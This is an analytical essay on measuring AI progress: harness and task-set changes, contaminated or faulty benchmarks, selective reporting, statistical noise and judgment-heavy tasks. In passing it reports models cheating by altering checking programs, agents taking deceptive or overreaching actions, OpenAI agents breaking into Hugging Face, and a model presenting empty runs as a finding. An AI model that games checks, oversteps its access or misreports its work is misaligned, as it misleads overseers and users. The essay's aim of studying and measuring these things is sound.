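An agent can succeed at a task without adding much to what its user produces, because the user may have to review the result or might not have done the task at all without AI. Some researchers have therefore studied users' output.

Epoch AI studied 41 core contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, whose code is public. It asked language models to estimate how long each accepted change would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of contributors' days contained work estimated at more than 24 hours, up from 2% a year earlier. Nobody can do 24 hours of work in a day unaided, so if the estimates are right, AI contributed a great deal on those days.

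Epoch AI treats its estimates as an upper limit on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or built something different. A person who can add a feature in ten minutes will add features that weren't worth a day, so counting each one as a day's work overstates the benefit. The models' time estimates could also be wrong.

AI's gains appear smaller when measured by software releases and downloads than by coding activity. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), whose work MIT Sloan describes in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% and software releases by 30%, without a matching rise in downloads.

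If the 180% rise in coding activity and the 30% rise in releases described the same developers, each release would now involve more than twice as much coding activity as before (2.8 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 2.2). Some of the extra activity may add features or reduce bugs, but some probably produces code that nobody needed. Developers also spend time deciding what to build and checking that it works, and faster coding does little to shorten either task.

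Downloads could have stayed flat even if AI had made developers much more productive, because people have only so much use for new software and a good program may go a long time without attracting users. These results strongly support Naam's case against treating lines of code as progress, but they are weaker evidence on whether models are becoming more capable.

### Why a gap may only mean a delay

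People who trust the trend can accept nearly all of this and still expect very capable AI soon. The commentator Richard Hanania quotes a critic, writing as Mouthy Infidel, who points to exponential growth on METR's chart, Epoch's index and other measures, and argues that "extrapolation of such trends suggests very short timelines." If time horizons on real work are always the same fraction of benchmark horizons, they double just as often and reach any given length only a fixed amount of time later.

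The delay is the number of doublings in the gap multiplied by the doubling time. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. The table uses METR's two recent doubling times. Its first row shows how much of the OpenAI gap would remain if expertise accounted for a factor of ten.

| Benchmark horizon compared with real horizon | Doublings | Delay if horizons double every 89 days | Delay if they double every 131 days |
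|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 times as long | 1.7 | 5 months | 7 months |
| 33 times as long | 5.0 | 15 months | 22 months |
| 41 times as long | 5.4 | 16 months | 23 months |
| 100 times as long | 6.6 | 19 months | 29 months |

A two-year delay matters a great deal to a company or government making plans. But a constant gap doesn't require someone who expects AI to automate most research by 2028 to move that date to 2050. Naam accepts this arithmetic, writing that even a hundredfold difference is only seven doublings.

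### Is the gap growing?

Naam replies that the gap between benchmarks and real work isn't constant. He says OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than *AI 2027* or extensions of METR's chart had predicted. If that continues, real work will fall further behind benchmarks every month.

OpenAI's March and October rates allow a rough check over a slightly longer period. Fitting the same curve to the March rates gives a 50% horizon of about 51 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 13 minutes. By October, the 50% horizon had grown to 133 minutes, a doubling about every five months, which is only slightly slower than METR's 131 days. The 80% horizon had grown only to 16 minutes, and at that pace it would take about 19 months to double.

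On this calculation, Naam is right about the 80% horizon, but his case would have been much weaker at 50%. The two horizons give different results because the October curve is less steep than the March one. Agents improved a lot on long tasks, but the fitted curve implies they improved very little on short ones.

On the long tasks, the odds of success rose at least as fast as the trend in time horizons predicts. With the slope METR found for Opus 4.5, a time horizon that doubles every 89 days would multiply the odds by about 2.7 over seven months. The odds rose 2.9-fold on two-to-four-hour tasks and 3.6-fold on four-to-eight-hour tasks. The gap appears to grow only when we extend the curve down to tasks of a few minutes.

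The adjustment for impossible tasks matters much more here than it did for the size of the gap. If one request in ten is impossible, an agent can never succeed at more than 90% of requests, and its success rate on short tasks will seem to stop improving as it approaches that limit. The next table shows the results of refitting the curve after removing an assumed share of impossible tasks from both months. The last column shows how long the real 80% horizon would take to reach 8.8 hours, the current benchmark figure, if it kept growing at the same rate.

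| Assumed share of impossible tasks | 80% horizon, March | 80% horizon, October | Time to double | Time to reach 8.8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months | almost 8 years |
| 10% | 15 minutes | 26 minutes | 9 months | a little over 3 years |
| 20% | 19 minutes | 44 minutes | 6 months | under 2 years |

In every row, the real horizon doubles more slowly than METR's benchmark horizon, which supports Naam's argument. But the wait could be under two years or almost eight, depending on a number that nobody outside OpenAI can check. Naam had OpenAI's monthly figures and made his own adjustment, so his estimate of the growth rate may well be better than any row here. His estimate still depends on what share of requests were impossible, and on whether that share changed as researchers learned what to ask for.

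OpenAI also tightened its security during the months Naam chose. On 20 July, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, the company shut down part of its training system, which it later restored with tighter restrictions. From 7 August it required Astra, its most capable model, to run in more secure research environments. If those rules kept researchers from using Astra for everyday work, they caused some of the slow growth from June to October, and that part is weak evidence about the models' abilities.

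A fixed set of real tasks would give a clearer answer. OpenAI could save several hundred of its researchers' requests, remove the impossible ones, measure how long the rest take people who know the code, and run each new model on them. The result would then no longer depend on the researchers' habits or on the difference between an expert's time and a newcomer's.

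## How to tell a real jump from a change in the measurement

A fixed set of tasks gives a clear comparison only if testers also keep the software, settings and scoring rules the same for every model. They often change at least one of these, and a change can move a score by as much as a year of ordinary progress would. When a score jumps, the first thing to check is whether any of them changed.

### One model in two harnesses

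ARC Prize gave GPT-6 Astra two scores on ARC-AGI-3 on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%, using the same games but different harnesses. ARC Prize's standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The other, the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and uses *compaction*, which summarises a conversation that has grown too long so that the model can continue.

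| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 points |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 points |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 points |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 points |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 points |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 points |

The adapter was also cheaper at every setting, at about $17,000 to $23,000 a run compared with $26,000 to $50,000. Using the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with reasoning effort set to none. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that this was 34 points more than Astra scored in the standard harness at maximum effort.

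OpenAI had found the same effect on an older model in July, when it looked into why GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8% (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). The official harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again at each move. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and Sol wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI wanted a higher score, but ARC Prize's own runs of Astra later showed an even larger gain.

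After Astra's launch, many people compared its score of 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, and TNW admits that it published this comparison too. Sol's score came from the standard harness and Astra's from the adapter. In the standard harness, Astra beat Sol by 54.9 points. The other 37.2 points of the apparent 92-point gap came from changing the harness. Astra was still a very large improvement, but the popular comparison made the gain look about two-thirds larger than it was.

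The standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, because it gives every model the same minimal interface. The adapter is closer to what a customer gets, since OpenAI uses the same two features in ChatGPT and Codex. ARC Prize now publishes both scores.

The ARC-AGI-3 scale is also easy to misread. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games, so 100% should not be read as the average human level. People can solve all the games, but the score depends on how few actions they use.

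### The same models on different tasks

In January 2026, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 that were confusing, faulty or easy to cheat on, and updated 53 others. It then measured some older models again.

| Model | Old horizon (minutes) | New horizon (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
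| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Revising the tasks made progress since 2023 look faster and the latest step look smaller. The horizon doubled 4.7 times between the first GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the old tasks and 5.9 times on the new ones, although neither model had changed. The step from GPT-5 to Opus 4.5 shrank from slightly more than one doubling to 0.6.

METR switched its testing software at the same time, but that explains little of the difference. When it ran o3 on the new tasks with both programs, it measured horizons of 116 and 119 minutes. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, and says it had no rigid rule for choosing them. Most of the new figures fell within the old confidence intervals, so METR's stated uncertainty had been fairly accurate.

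A time horizon therefore describes a model on a particular set of tasks. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's method to mathematical programming puzzles and reached the same conclusion. The resulting horizons depended on the choice of human baseline, the family of tasks and the mix of attempts available for each model.

Even a measure with no tasks can change in this way. OpenAI's perplexity graph, which showed no improvement in base models for almost three years, compares how well models predict text. thezvi reports a concern that the graph may not correct for OpenAI's switch, with GPT-4o, to a new way of splitting text into *tokens*, the pieces in which models read it. Suppose a model needs 500 bits to predict a passage of 250 tokens. That is 2 bits per token, or a perplexity of 4. If the new method splits the same passage into 200 longer tokens,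 the same 500 bits come to 2.5 bits per token, or a perplexity of about 5.7. The model would seem to have got worse, even though it predicts the passage equally well.

### Faulty tasks and familiar ones

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 bug fixes and other changes from real software projects, and companies long cited it in almost every launch of a coding model. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of the benchmark that examined 138 problems models often failed. According to The Decoder, at least 59.4% of these problems had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that frontier models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training.

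That is at least 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the whole set. Faulty tests lower scores, while problems the model has already seen raise them. A model that writes its own correct solution may fail a faulty test, but one that has memorized the original programmer's solution will pass. Near the top of the scale, a higher score may therefore reflect more memorized solutions.

Keeping a benchmark's problems private helps keep models from seeing them in advance, but the problems can still contain mistakes. Epoch AI kept most of FrontierMath private and still had to correct or remove 19 of the 50 hardest problems.

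Astra may have benefited from familiar tasks on ExploitBench, a computer security benchmark. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a score of 100%. On a version rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities, Astra scored 39%, according to a commentary also titled *GPT-6 Astra* by the Italian technology firm noze. Descriptions of old vulnerabilities are often public, so a model may have seen them in training. But the rebuilt tasks may also be harder, so we can't attribute the whole 61-point drop to memory.

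### Counting attempts that cheat

Models sometimes pass a test by cheating, for example by finding the expected answers or changing the program that checks their work. The tester can count the attempt as a failure, because the model didn't do the task, or as a success, because the checking program accepted it. The tester can also discard the attempt, because it doesn't show whether the model could have done the task honestly.

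The way METR scores cheating has little effect on the estimates for most models, but it had a large effect for GPT-5.6 Sol. In June 2026, METR estimated the model's 50% time horizon at 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on the scoring rule. Going from 11 hours to 270 takes 4.6 doublings, which would be 13 to 20 months of progress at METR's recent rates, but here the difference comes entirely from the scoring rule. METR did not consider the figures robust.

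Counting cheating as failure gives the lowest score and the most useful one for someone who needs the work done, though it may understate what the model could do without cheating. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Benchmarks* scores this way, giving zero to attempts that would have passed but broke the rules. It also publishes how often each model did this, so readers can see whether a model's score fell because it got worse at coding or because it cheated more.

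### How much the time horizon can bear

Several researchers have re-examined METR's horizon, and their work helps to separate its reliable parts from its fragile ones.

METR's newer data release contains 24,008 runs, but a model's repeated attempts at a task tend to end the same way. In an October 2026 paper covering 228 tasks and 26 models, Fithian and Drew Nguyen found that all of a model's attempts at a task had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% expected if the attempts were independent. A tenth attempt therefore adds little information, and the effective sample size is closer to 228, the number of tasks, or even to 79, the number of families of similar tasks.

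The 83% also suggests that success falls so gradually as tasks get longer in large part because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty.

The horizon curve alone can't show whether a jump is real. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues that such curves can't show how an agent's risk of failure changes during a task, but that repeated runs can, under certain assumptions. It also warns that METR's old and new task sets share 155 tasks. The new set is therefore not an independent confirmation of the old one.

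METR has no valid measurement of how long people take on 29% of its tasks and uses an expert's estimate instead. The shortage is worst for long tasks. In January, only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had times from people who had done them. The old set had 14 such tasks, and METR had timed people on 6 of them. The best models of 2026 have horizons in this range. The full title of METR's November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, says that capabilities "are getting harder to measure", and Newsroom America describes the longest new tasks as *estimated* to take people far longer than the old ones.

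ErnestScribbler's analysis of 29 November found the doubling time much more robust than the horizons themselves. Including the uncertainty in human times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. Accounting for people's failed attempts made the horizons 28% to 47% longer. That makes sense, because METR averages only successful attempts, and someone who gives up after five hours would probably have needed more than five.

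ErnestScribbler couldn't test for one bias without more data from METR. If METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest people, those tasks look shorter than they would for a typical expert. Suppose the people who did five-hour tasks were twice as fast as those who did five-minute tasks. The true gap between the two lengths would then be 6.9 doublings instead of 5.9. Models would have crossed this larger gap in the same time, so a doubling time of 131 days would fall to about 112.

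The usual defence of the trend is that other benchmarks show a similar one. A critic writing at Transformer objects that many of those benchmarks also rely on unrealistic tasks and on guesses about how long people take to do them, and that AI companies tune their models for all of them. If the benchmarks share the same errors, their agreement is weaker evidence for the trend than it seems.

Fithian and Nguyen found that difficulty stays roughly flat for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes, so multiplying the horizon by the same factor doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. This mainly affects six older models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest models, their curves nearly match METR's, and they don't dispute that growth is exponential.

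They also estimated each model's ability directly from which tasks it solved, without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these estimates matched METR's published horizons almost exactly, and more closely than the researchers' corrected horizons did. METR's chart may therefore be a good measure of general ability at software tasks even where it is a poor measure of task length.

The warning about longer tasks matters more for a reader in late 2026. Difficulty may not keep rising with task length at the same rate beyond the current range, which ends at about 30 hours. If tasks of 30 to 100 hours are about equally hard for AI, a small improvement could more than triple the horizon, and the chart would show a huge jump. If difficulty rises steeply with length instead, a large improvement would look like a stall.

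**The choice of curve can change the result.** When METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its statistical model in March, the 50% horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%, while those of earlier models changed less. METR also says that results are becoming more sensitive to such choices as fewer tasks remain that the best models can't do.

The 80% horizon is even more fragile. METR (2026) explained in January that its curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can't fit the top and bottom separately. An improvement on hard tasks can therefore lower the 80% horizon. In October, for example, agents succeeded on 46% of OpenAI's own two-to-four-hour research requests and 35% of its four-to-eight-hour ones, which gives an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. If the 35% rose to 40% and nothing else changed, the agents would be better, but the fitted curve would flatten and its 80% horizon would drop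 to about 2 minutes.

This weakens the evidence that agents' performance on real work is falling further behind their performance on benchmarks, since much of that evidence came from slow growth in an 80% horizon. It doesn't refute the claim, because OpenAI hasn't published success rates for short tasks that could show whether agents really stopped improving on them.

The choice of curve matters most for forecasts. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) fitted four reasonable growth curves to METR's data. The curves fitted about equally well and gave similar estimates for the past, but their forecasts differed widely. Moss also claims in the title that 80% horizons are off by an order of magnitude. METR's data are good evidence of rapid growth since 2023, but they can't show on their own whether that growth is speeding up.

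### One announcement, read in full

A single launch claim can involve several of these problems at once. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* claims that Astra beats Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, at about 5% of the cost. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, built the test with more than 300 experts from different fields. Even the first leader passed fewer than a quarter of the tasks, according to The Executive Brief's *GPT-5.5 tops Agents' Last Exam with 24.0%*.

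IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that OpenAI used the test's partial-credit score, not the pass rate. Astra's 5.5-point lead over Fable could therefore mean that it finished about six more tasks, or that it got slightly further on every task but finished none that Fable didn't. The difference matters to a customer who needs finished work.

The two scores also cover different tasks. Astra's covers all 122, while Fable's covers 113 because the leaderboard left out nine tasks on which another model had replaced Fable. Suppose Fable scored 50% on its 113 tasks and Astra scored 55.5% on all 122. Astra's lead on the shared 113 would be about 2 points if it got full marks on the nine extra tasks, and about 10 points if it got nothing on them. So the missing tasks probably don't explain the whole lead, but they could explain more than half of it.

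Leaving out the nine tasks may have favored Fable. A customer who gave Fable those tasks would have received the other model's work, and might reasonably count that against the product.

The lead may also come from luck, since a different set of tasks would have given different scores. The *standard error* of the lead measures how much it would typically vary from one set of tasks to another. For a pass/fail test, the standard error of one model's score is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the share of tasks passed and n is the number of tasks. With p near 50%, this gives about 4.5 points for 122 tasks and 4.7 for 113. If each model had faced its own random set of tasks, the standard error of the difference would be √(4.5² + 4.7²), or about 6.5 points. A lead of 5.5 points would then be smaller than its standard error, and so very weak evidence of a real difference.

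The real figure is smaller for two reasons. With partial credit, many scores fall between zero and full marks, so they vary less than pass-or-fail results. If they were spread evenly over the whole range, the standard error would fall to 3.8 points. The models also attempted mostly the same tasks, so a set with many hard tasks lowers both scores and has less effect on the difference between them.

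| Assumption | Standard error of the lead | Lead divided by standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail, separate tasks | 6.5 points | 0.8 |
| Partial credit spread evenly, separate tasks | 3.8 points | 1.5 |
| The same, but shared tasks with a correlation of 0.5 | 2.7 points | 2.0 |

Statisticians usually take a difference seriously only if it is at least about twice its standard error. The difference OpenAI claims might just reach that, but we can't tell without the scores on each task. Anyone with those scores could calculate the standard error in a few minutes, and it would be good if companies published it.

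The cost comparison has a different problem. OpenAI ran Astra at its "xhigh" setting and compared it with Fable at maximum effort. This makes Astra's lead more impressive if more effort helps, but it also maximizes Fable's cost. The last few points of a score often cost the most, so a cheaper setting might have cut Fable's bill a lot with little loss of quality. The 5% is therefore a fair price comparison only for someone who would run Fable at maximum effort.

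IBTimes UK also reports that the new Astra scored 5.2 points more than September's GPT-6 Astra, at less than a third of the cost. By subtraction, the September model was already 0.3 points ahead of Fable 5.2, which came out two months later. On this test, then, OpenAI improved on its own previous model in November rather than overtaking Anthropic. The lower cost is probably more important than the higher score.

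Even so, Astra is probably better than Fable at this kind of assignment, and it is much cheaper at the settings OpenAI chose. But the test doesn't show that either model can replace an employee. When Hong tried both on real work at Epoch AI, neither met the standard Epoch sets for its staff.

### What a record is worth

Steady growth produces frequent records, so the records that usually come with launches don't prove repeated jumps. If the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rises by 15 points a year and a new model takes the lead every seven weeks, each record should beat the last by about 2 points (15 × 7/52). About seven models a year could then truthfully be called the most capable ever.

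By Epoch's rule of thumb, five points correspond to a doubling of the time horizon, so each new leader would manage tasks about a third longer than the previous one could. People could call that a jump every seven weeks even if growth stayed on a straight line.

The expected gain depends on how long the last record stood.

| Time since the last record | Gain that steady growth predicts |
|---|---|
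| 3 weeks | 0.9 points |
| 7 weeks | 2.0 points |
| 4 months | 5 points |
| 6 months | 7.5 points |

A 5-point gain after four months is ordinary, but the same gain after three weeks would be more than five times what steady growth predicts. Only the difference between the actual and predicted gains should change a reader's mind about the pace of progress. A new record by itself is almost no evidence either way, because people who believe in jumps and people who believe in a steady trend both expected one.

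Records would appear even if progress stopped. Four large US companies had released 44 models in 2026 by mid-November. If 44 equally capable models took the same test one after another, and only luck separated their scores, the first would set a record by default. The second would have a one-in-two chance of beating it, the third a one-in-three chance of beating both, and so on. These chances add up to an average of 4.4 records. Luck also makes the record holder look better than it is, because a model with a lucky score is more likely to hold the record.

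A surprising gain is therefore worth checking against the company's next few models, which should stay above the old trend if the company has really moved to a higher level. Claude Mythos Preview was a real departure from Anthropic's trend, but the next public model was almost back on it, so METR had to rely on unreleased models to argue that the change had lasted.

### The results a company leaves out

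A company also chooses which tests to show. Suppose two companies have equally good models, the models are compared on ten benchmarks, and chance gives each comparison a standard error of 4 points. Each model will lead on about five of the ten, and its biggest lead will average about 6 points. Each company can then publish a chart of accurate scores on which its own model clearly wins.

GPT-6 Astra's launch shows how much the choice of benchmarks can matter. OpenAI's opening paragraph gives the near-perfect scores on FrontierMath Tier 4, ARC-AGI-3 and ExploitBench. Further down, according to noze, the company's own tables put Astra fourth on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index and last on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. Far fewer people read those tables than the opening paragraph.

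The size of a new model's lead also depends on which rival scores it is compared with. On the coding test DeepSWE, OpenAI's table gave Astra 74.1%. Vellum relays a complaint from the technology site The New Stack that OpenAI's chart used a score of 67.4% for Claude Fable 5.1, which made Astra's lead look bigger than it did in the broader set of results. The public leaderboard already had Claude Opus 5 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash at about 74%, with overlapping margins of error, and Meta had reported 75.4% for one of its models earlier that week.

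Choosing an index's tests in advance avoids some of this, but luck still affects the scores. Artificial Analysis's coding index gives equal weight to three benchmarks with 132, 66 and 124 tasks. If every task were pass/fail and models passed about half, one model's index score would have a standard error of about 3 points from the choice of tasks alone. The firm averages three attempts per task, which reduces the effect of variation between attempts but not of the choice of tasks. A lead of one or two points on such an index is therefore weak evidence that one model is better, even when the tester has no stake in the result.

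### Questions to ask of a new result

1. Did both models use the same harness, and at what effort settings? If not, look for a pair of scores that did.
2. Did they attempt the same version of the same tasks, under the same rules for cheating and for help from other models?
3. Does the score count finished tasks or partial progress?
4. How many tasks were there, and is the lead at least twice its standard error?
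5. Could the model have seen the tasks in training, and has anyone checked them for mistakes?
6. How long did the previous record stand, and how much would steady growth have added in that time?
7. Who chose the test, and how did the model do on the tests missing from the headline?

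## Whether skill at checkable tasks carries over to tasks that need judgment

Even a result that passes all seven of these checks may not show how well the model does work that no program can mark. A *checkable task* is one whose success a program can test quickly, such as writing code that has to pass a set of tests. A *judgment task* is one whose quality is ill-defined or slow to confirm, such as choosing a research direction. Most of the records of 2026 come from checkable tasks, and they are a fair guide to the rest of a job only if the skill behind them carries over to judgment tasks. Otherwise, a model that gets full marks in mathematics could still be a poor researcher.

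### Why checkable tasks improve fastest

In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) reported that developers now use reinforcement learning to improve reasoning in all major general-purpose models. The gains were striking where answers are easy to verify. Reinforcement learning needs a grade for every attempt, and a program can grade millions of attempts when the answers are easy to check.

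In one common version of the method, a model tries the same problem many times, and training compares each attempt's score with the average score. Suppose a pass scores 1 and a failure 0, and 4 of 16 attempts pass. The average is 0.25, so each pass is 0.75 above it and each failure 0.25 below. Training then makes the choices in the four passing attempts more likely and those in the other twelve slightly less likely. If all 16 attempts pass, or all 16 fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. Developers therefore need a large supply of problems at about the right difficulty, with grades they can trust.

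Judgment tasks are hard to train on because their grades are unreliable. Suppose half of a model's research proposals are good, and a grader judges each one correctly 60% of the time. Good proposals then pass 60% of the time and bad ones 40%, a difference of 20 percentage points, compared with 100 for a perfect grader. The model would need about 25 times as many proposals to learn as reliably as it would with perfect grades.

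Grades can also come too slowly. A set of tests that runs in a minute can grade more than 250,000 attempts in six months, while a single research direction may take that long to succeed or fail.

More attempts can average out a grader's random errors but not its consistent preferences. If graders tend to favour confident reports, the model will learn to sound confident, and longer training will strengthen the habit. Something like this may already be happening. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, found that agents given hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete them or appear to. In his review of GPT-6.2 Astra, thezvi writes that the model seems very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user intended.

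### Two predictions

People who expect skill to carry over think that training on mathematics and code teaches general habits, such as breaking a problem into parts, noticing mistakes and keeping track of a long-term goal. Writing a good research plan requires all of these. Judgment tasks also contain checkable parts, and a model that handles those parts better should produce better work overall. They therefore expect scores on judgment tasks to rise along with scores on checkable ones, perhaps after a delay.

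Others expect a lasting gap between skill at checkable tasks and judgment, because training improves what someone can grade. If they are right, judgment will improve slowly, and the gap will grow as companies put more effort into reinforcement learning.

Skill could also carry over only partially. If every ten points gained on checkable tasks brought three points on judgment tasks, each new model would show better judgment than the last, but the gap between the two kinds of task would widen with every release. Better results on judgment tasks are therefore not enough to show that skill carries over fully. We also need to know how much the models improved on checkable tasks over the same period.

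Some evidence for a gap comes from within programming. In April 2026, Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three of four measures, all three of which relied heavily on programming and mathematics. The speedup apparently came with the arrival of reasoning models, which improved roughly two to three times as fast as other models. The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code, with no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that companies had not focused their recent training on that setting.

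A program can also mark WeirdML, so being checkable may not be enough for a task to show a change in the pace of progress. Skill seems not to have carried over fully even between kinds of programming. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change of pace.

Results from a strategy game, however, suggest that some skill does carry over. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that within six months the best models went from struggling to beat *Slay the Spire* to winning over 90% of runs at its base difficulty. A player has to make choices that pay off much later, and unless companies trained their models on the game, the models gained that skill from other training. The result is evidence that models plan further ahead than they used to, but because the game ends in a clear win or loss, it is much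 weaker evidence that they can judge whether a plan is worth pursuing.

### Passing the tests and satisfying the reviewer

In software, people can judge code that automated tests have already checked. In a study published in March 2026, METR asked maintainers, the programmers who decide which changes go into a project, to review code that AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the benchmark's tests.

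OpenAI's audit had found the opposite fault, tests that rejected correct solutions. So an automatic score can be too low on some tasks and too high on others. A code change can also pass every test and still be hard to read, break something the tests don't cover, or ignore how the rest of the project works.

The study tested agents from mid-2024 to late 2025, so its results don't describe the models of November 2026. The agents also couldn't revise their work after comments, as a human contributor would, and maintainers reject many changes written by people. Still, the finding is strong evidence that a SWE-bench score overstates how much finished work a user gets. If a model passes 70% of the tasks, perhaps 35% of its changes are ready to use.

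However, a fixed rejection rate would not show a growing gap. If maintainers always accept half of the changes that pass the tests, a model that passes twice as many tasks also produces twice as many acceptable changes. Quality is falling behind only if maintainers accept a smaller share of passing changes as test scores rise.

This spring, METR saw a similar split in a wider range of work. Agents finished software projects that would take human experts days or weeks when progress was easy to verify. In one benchmark, MirrorCode, agents have to recreate a complex program without seeing its source code, a task that can take a person weeks, and their work is checked against the original program. Agents did significantly worse on challenges that needed strategic judgment, stealth or a good model of an opponent. METR based these findings on several benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and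 what companies told it about their own use of agents.

The July 2026 test by Kirgis and colleagues, which used two unpublished AI papers, shows the same split within single projects. The agents did all the engineering themselves, so better coding alone would probably not have gotten either paper accepted.

OpenAI's success rates fit this division less well. Its agents did far better at monitoring training runs than at writing code to run finished models, although code is usually easier to test than a decision about whether a training run looks healthy. How hard a task is for an agent clearly depends on more than whether a program can check the result. The size and age of the surrounding code may matter as much.

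### METR's judgment tasks

METR acknowledged this limitation in its original paper on time horizons. In a passage Witkin quotes in *Against the METR graph*, METR wrote that the constraints of automatic scoring "tend to reduce task open-endedness, and the need for sensible value judgments". METR also wrote that none of the tasks involve other agents and that few require careful use of a limited resource.

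The November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues added tasks that need judgment, chosen for their relevance to automating AI research. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers, who are experts because they do this work themselves, scored the designs. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful.

Designing an evaluation is a good example of a task that needs judgment. The designer has to choose something worth measuring, find tasks that measure it and not something easier, and anticipate how a model might cheat. A program can confirm that the finished evaluation runs, but it may take months to find out whether anybody learns something from the results.

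In another task, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This task tests whether a model can recognise good work, which may matter more than producing it. A model that could reliably pick the best of its own 20 research ideas could make up for a low average by generating many. Developers could also use its scores to train models in fields where no program can grade the work. A model that judges arguments worse than people do would be a poor grader, because its mistakes would carry over to the models trained on its scores.

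The scores for philosophical arguments need some caution because no answer key exists. Such a test has to use somebody's opinion as the standard, so a model that disagrees may be wrong or may just have a different view. People trained like the graders will tend to agree with them, which could inflate the human score.

The evaluation designs did improve. METR calls newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while models a year ago were "clearly below the bar". None of the designs were useful, but a design could still be above the bar if the bar requires less than usefulness.

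If each design is scored only as useful or not useful, the count of useful designs can stay at zero while a graded scale shows models getting closer. The same issue arose in the older dispute over emergent abilities.

Matt Putz, a METR researcher who contributed to the report, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist and incoming professor at the University of California, Berkeley, was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks. He welcomed the more creative evaluations but said a fuller understanding needs much more work.

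### Epoch AI's own jobs

In October 2026, Epoch AI tried to hand its own work to AI by giving six models 11 tasks that its staff do regularly, including designing graphics, planning research projects and drafting short research articles (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Epoch scored each task against a rubric, a list of requirements that a human employee's work would also have to meet. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over.

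Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had the highest average score, 65%. Hong and colleagues warn that this doesn't mean the models are 65% of the way to automation, because they may have met the easier requirements and missed the hard ones. Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if a person had submitted it.

A model that meets 65% of requirements on average is still far from producing finished work. If a task had ten requirements and a model met each one independently 65% of the time, it would meet all ten about 1% of the time. To meet all ten half the time, it would have to meet each one about 93% of the time. Real requirements aren't independent, since a model that misunderstands a task will miss several together, but at a 65% average the work would still usually need repairs.

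The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that required judgment or picking up a pattern from examples. They could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into feasible experiments.

GPT-6 Astra made one of the mistakes while running a pilot experiment. It set the tested models' output limit too low, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. The code worked, so an automatic test would probably have passed it. An experienced researcher would have wondered why so many runs were empty.

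Fable 5.1's failure on the graphic design task was more ordinary. It had many examples of Epoch's style, but its chart was too cluttered with information to get the point across, even if all of that information was correct. The human designer's chart was clean and simple.

None of the six models that Hong tested in November, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met the employee standard either. The October average of 65% is for the previous models, so we can't use it to judge how far short the new ones fell.

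Epoch's method also makes complete success less likely to appear in the results. The researchers removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. Removing such tasks helps show what models still can't do, but if Epoch removes each task once models master it, the remaining tasks will always be ones that models fail, and the average will understate progress. The chart task is evidence of improvement, since models failed every task when Epoch researcher Anson Ho first tried to automate his job in February. It is also one of the most clearly defined tasks in the collection.

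### Signs of better judgment

Some users think recent models have better taste. One example is the strategy game that Claude Opus 5.5 improved for Willison, because no program can check whether a game is fun. If his impression is right, the models' judgment has improved in some ways along with their coding.

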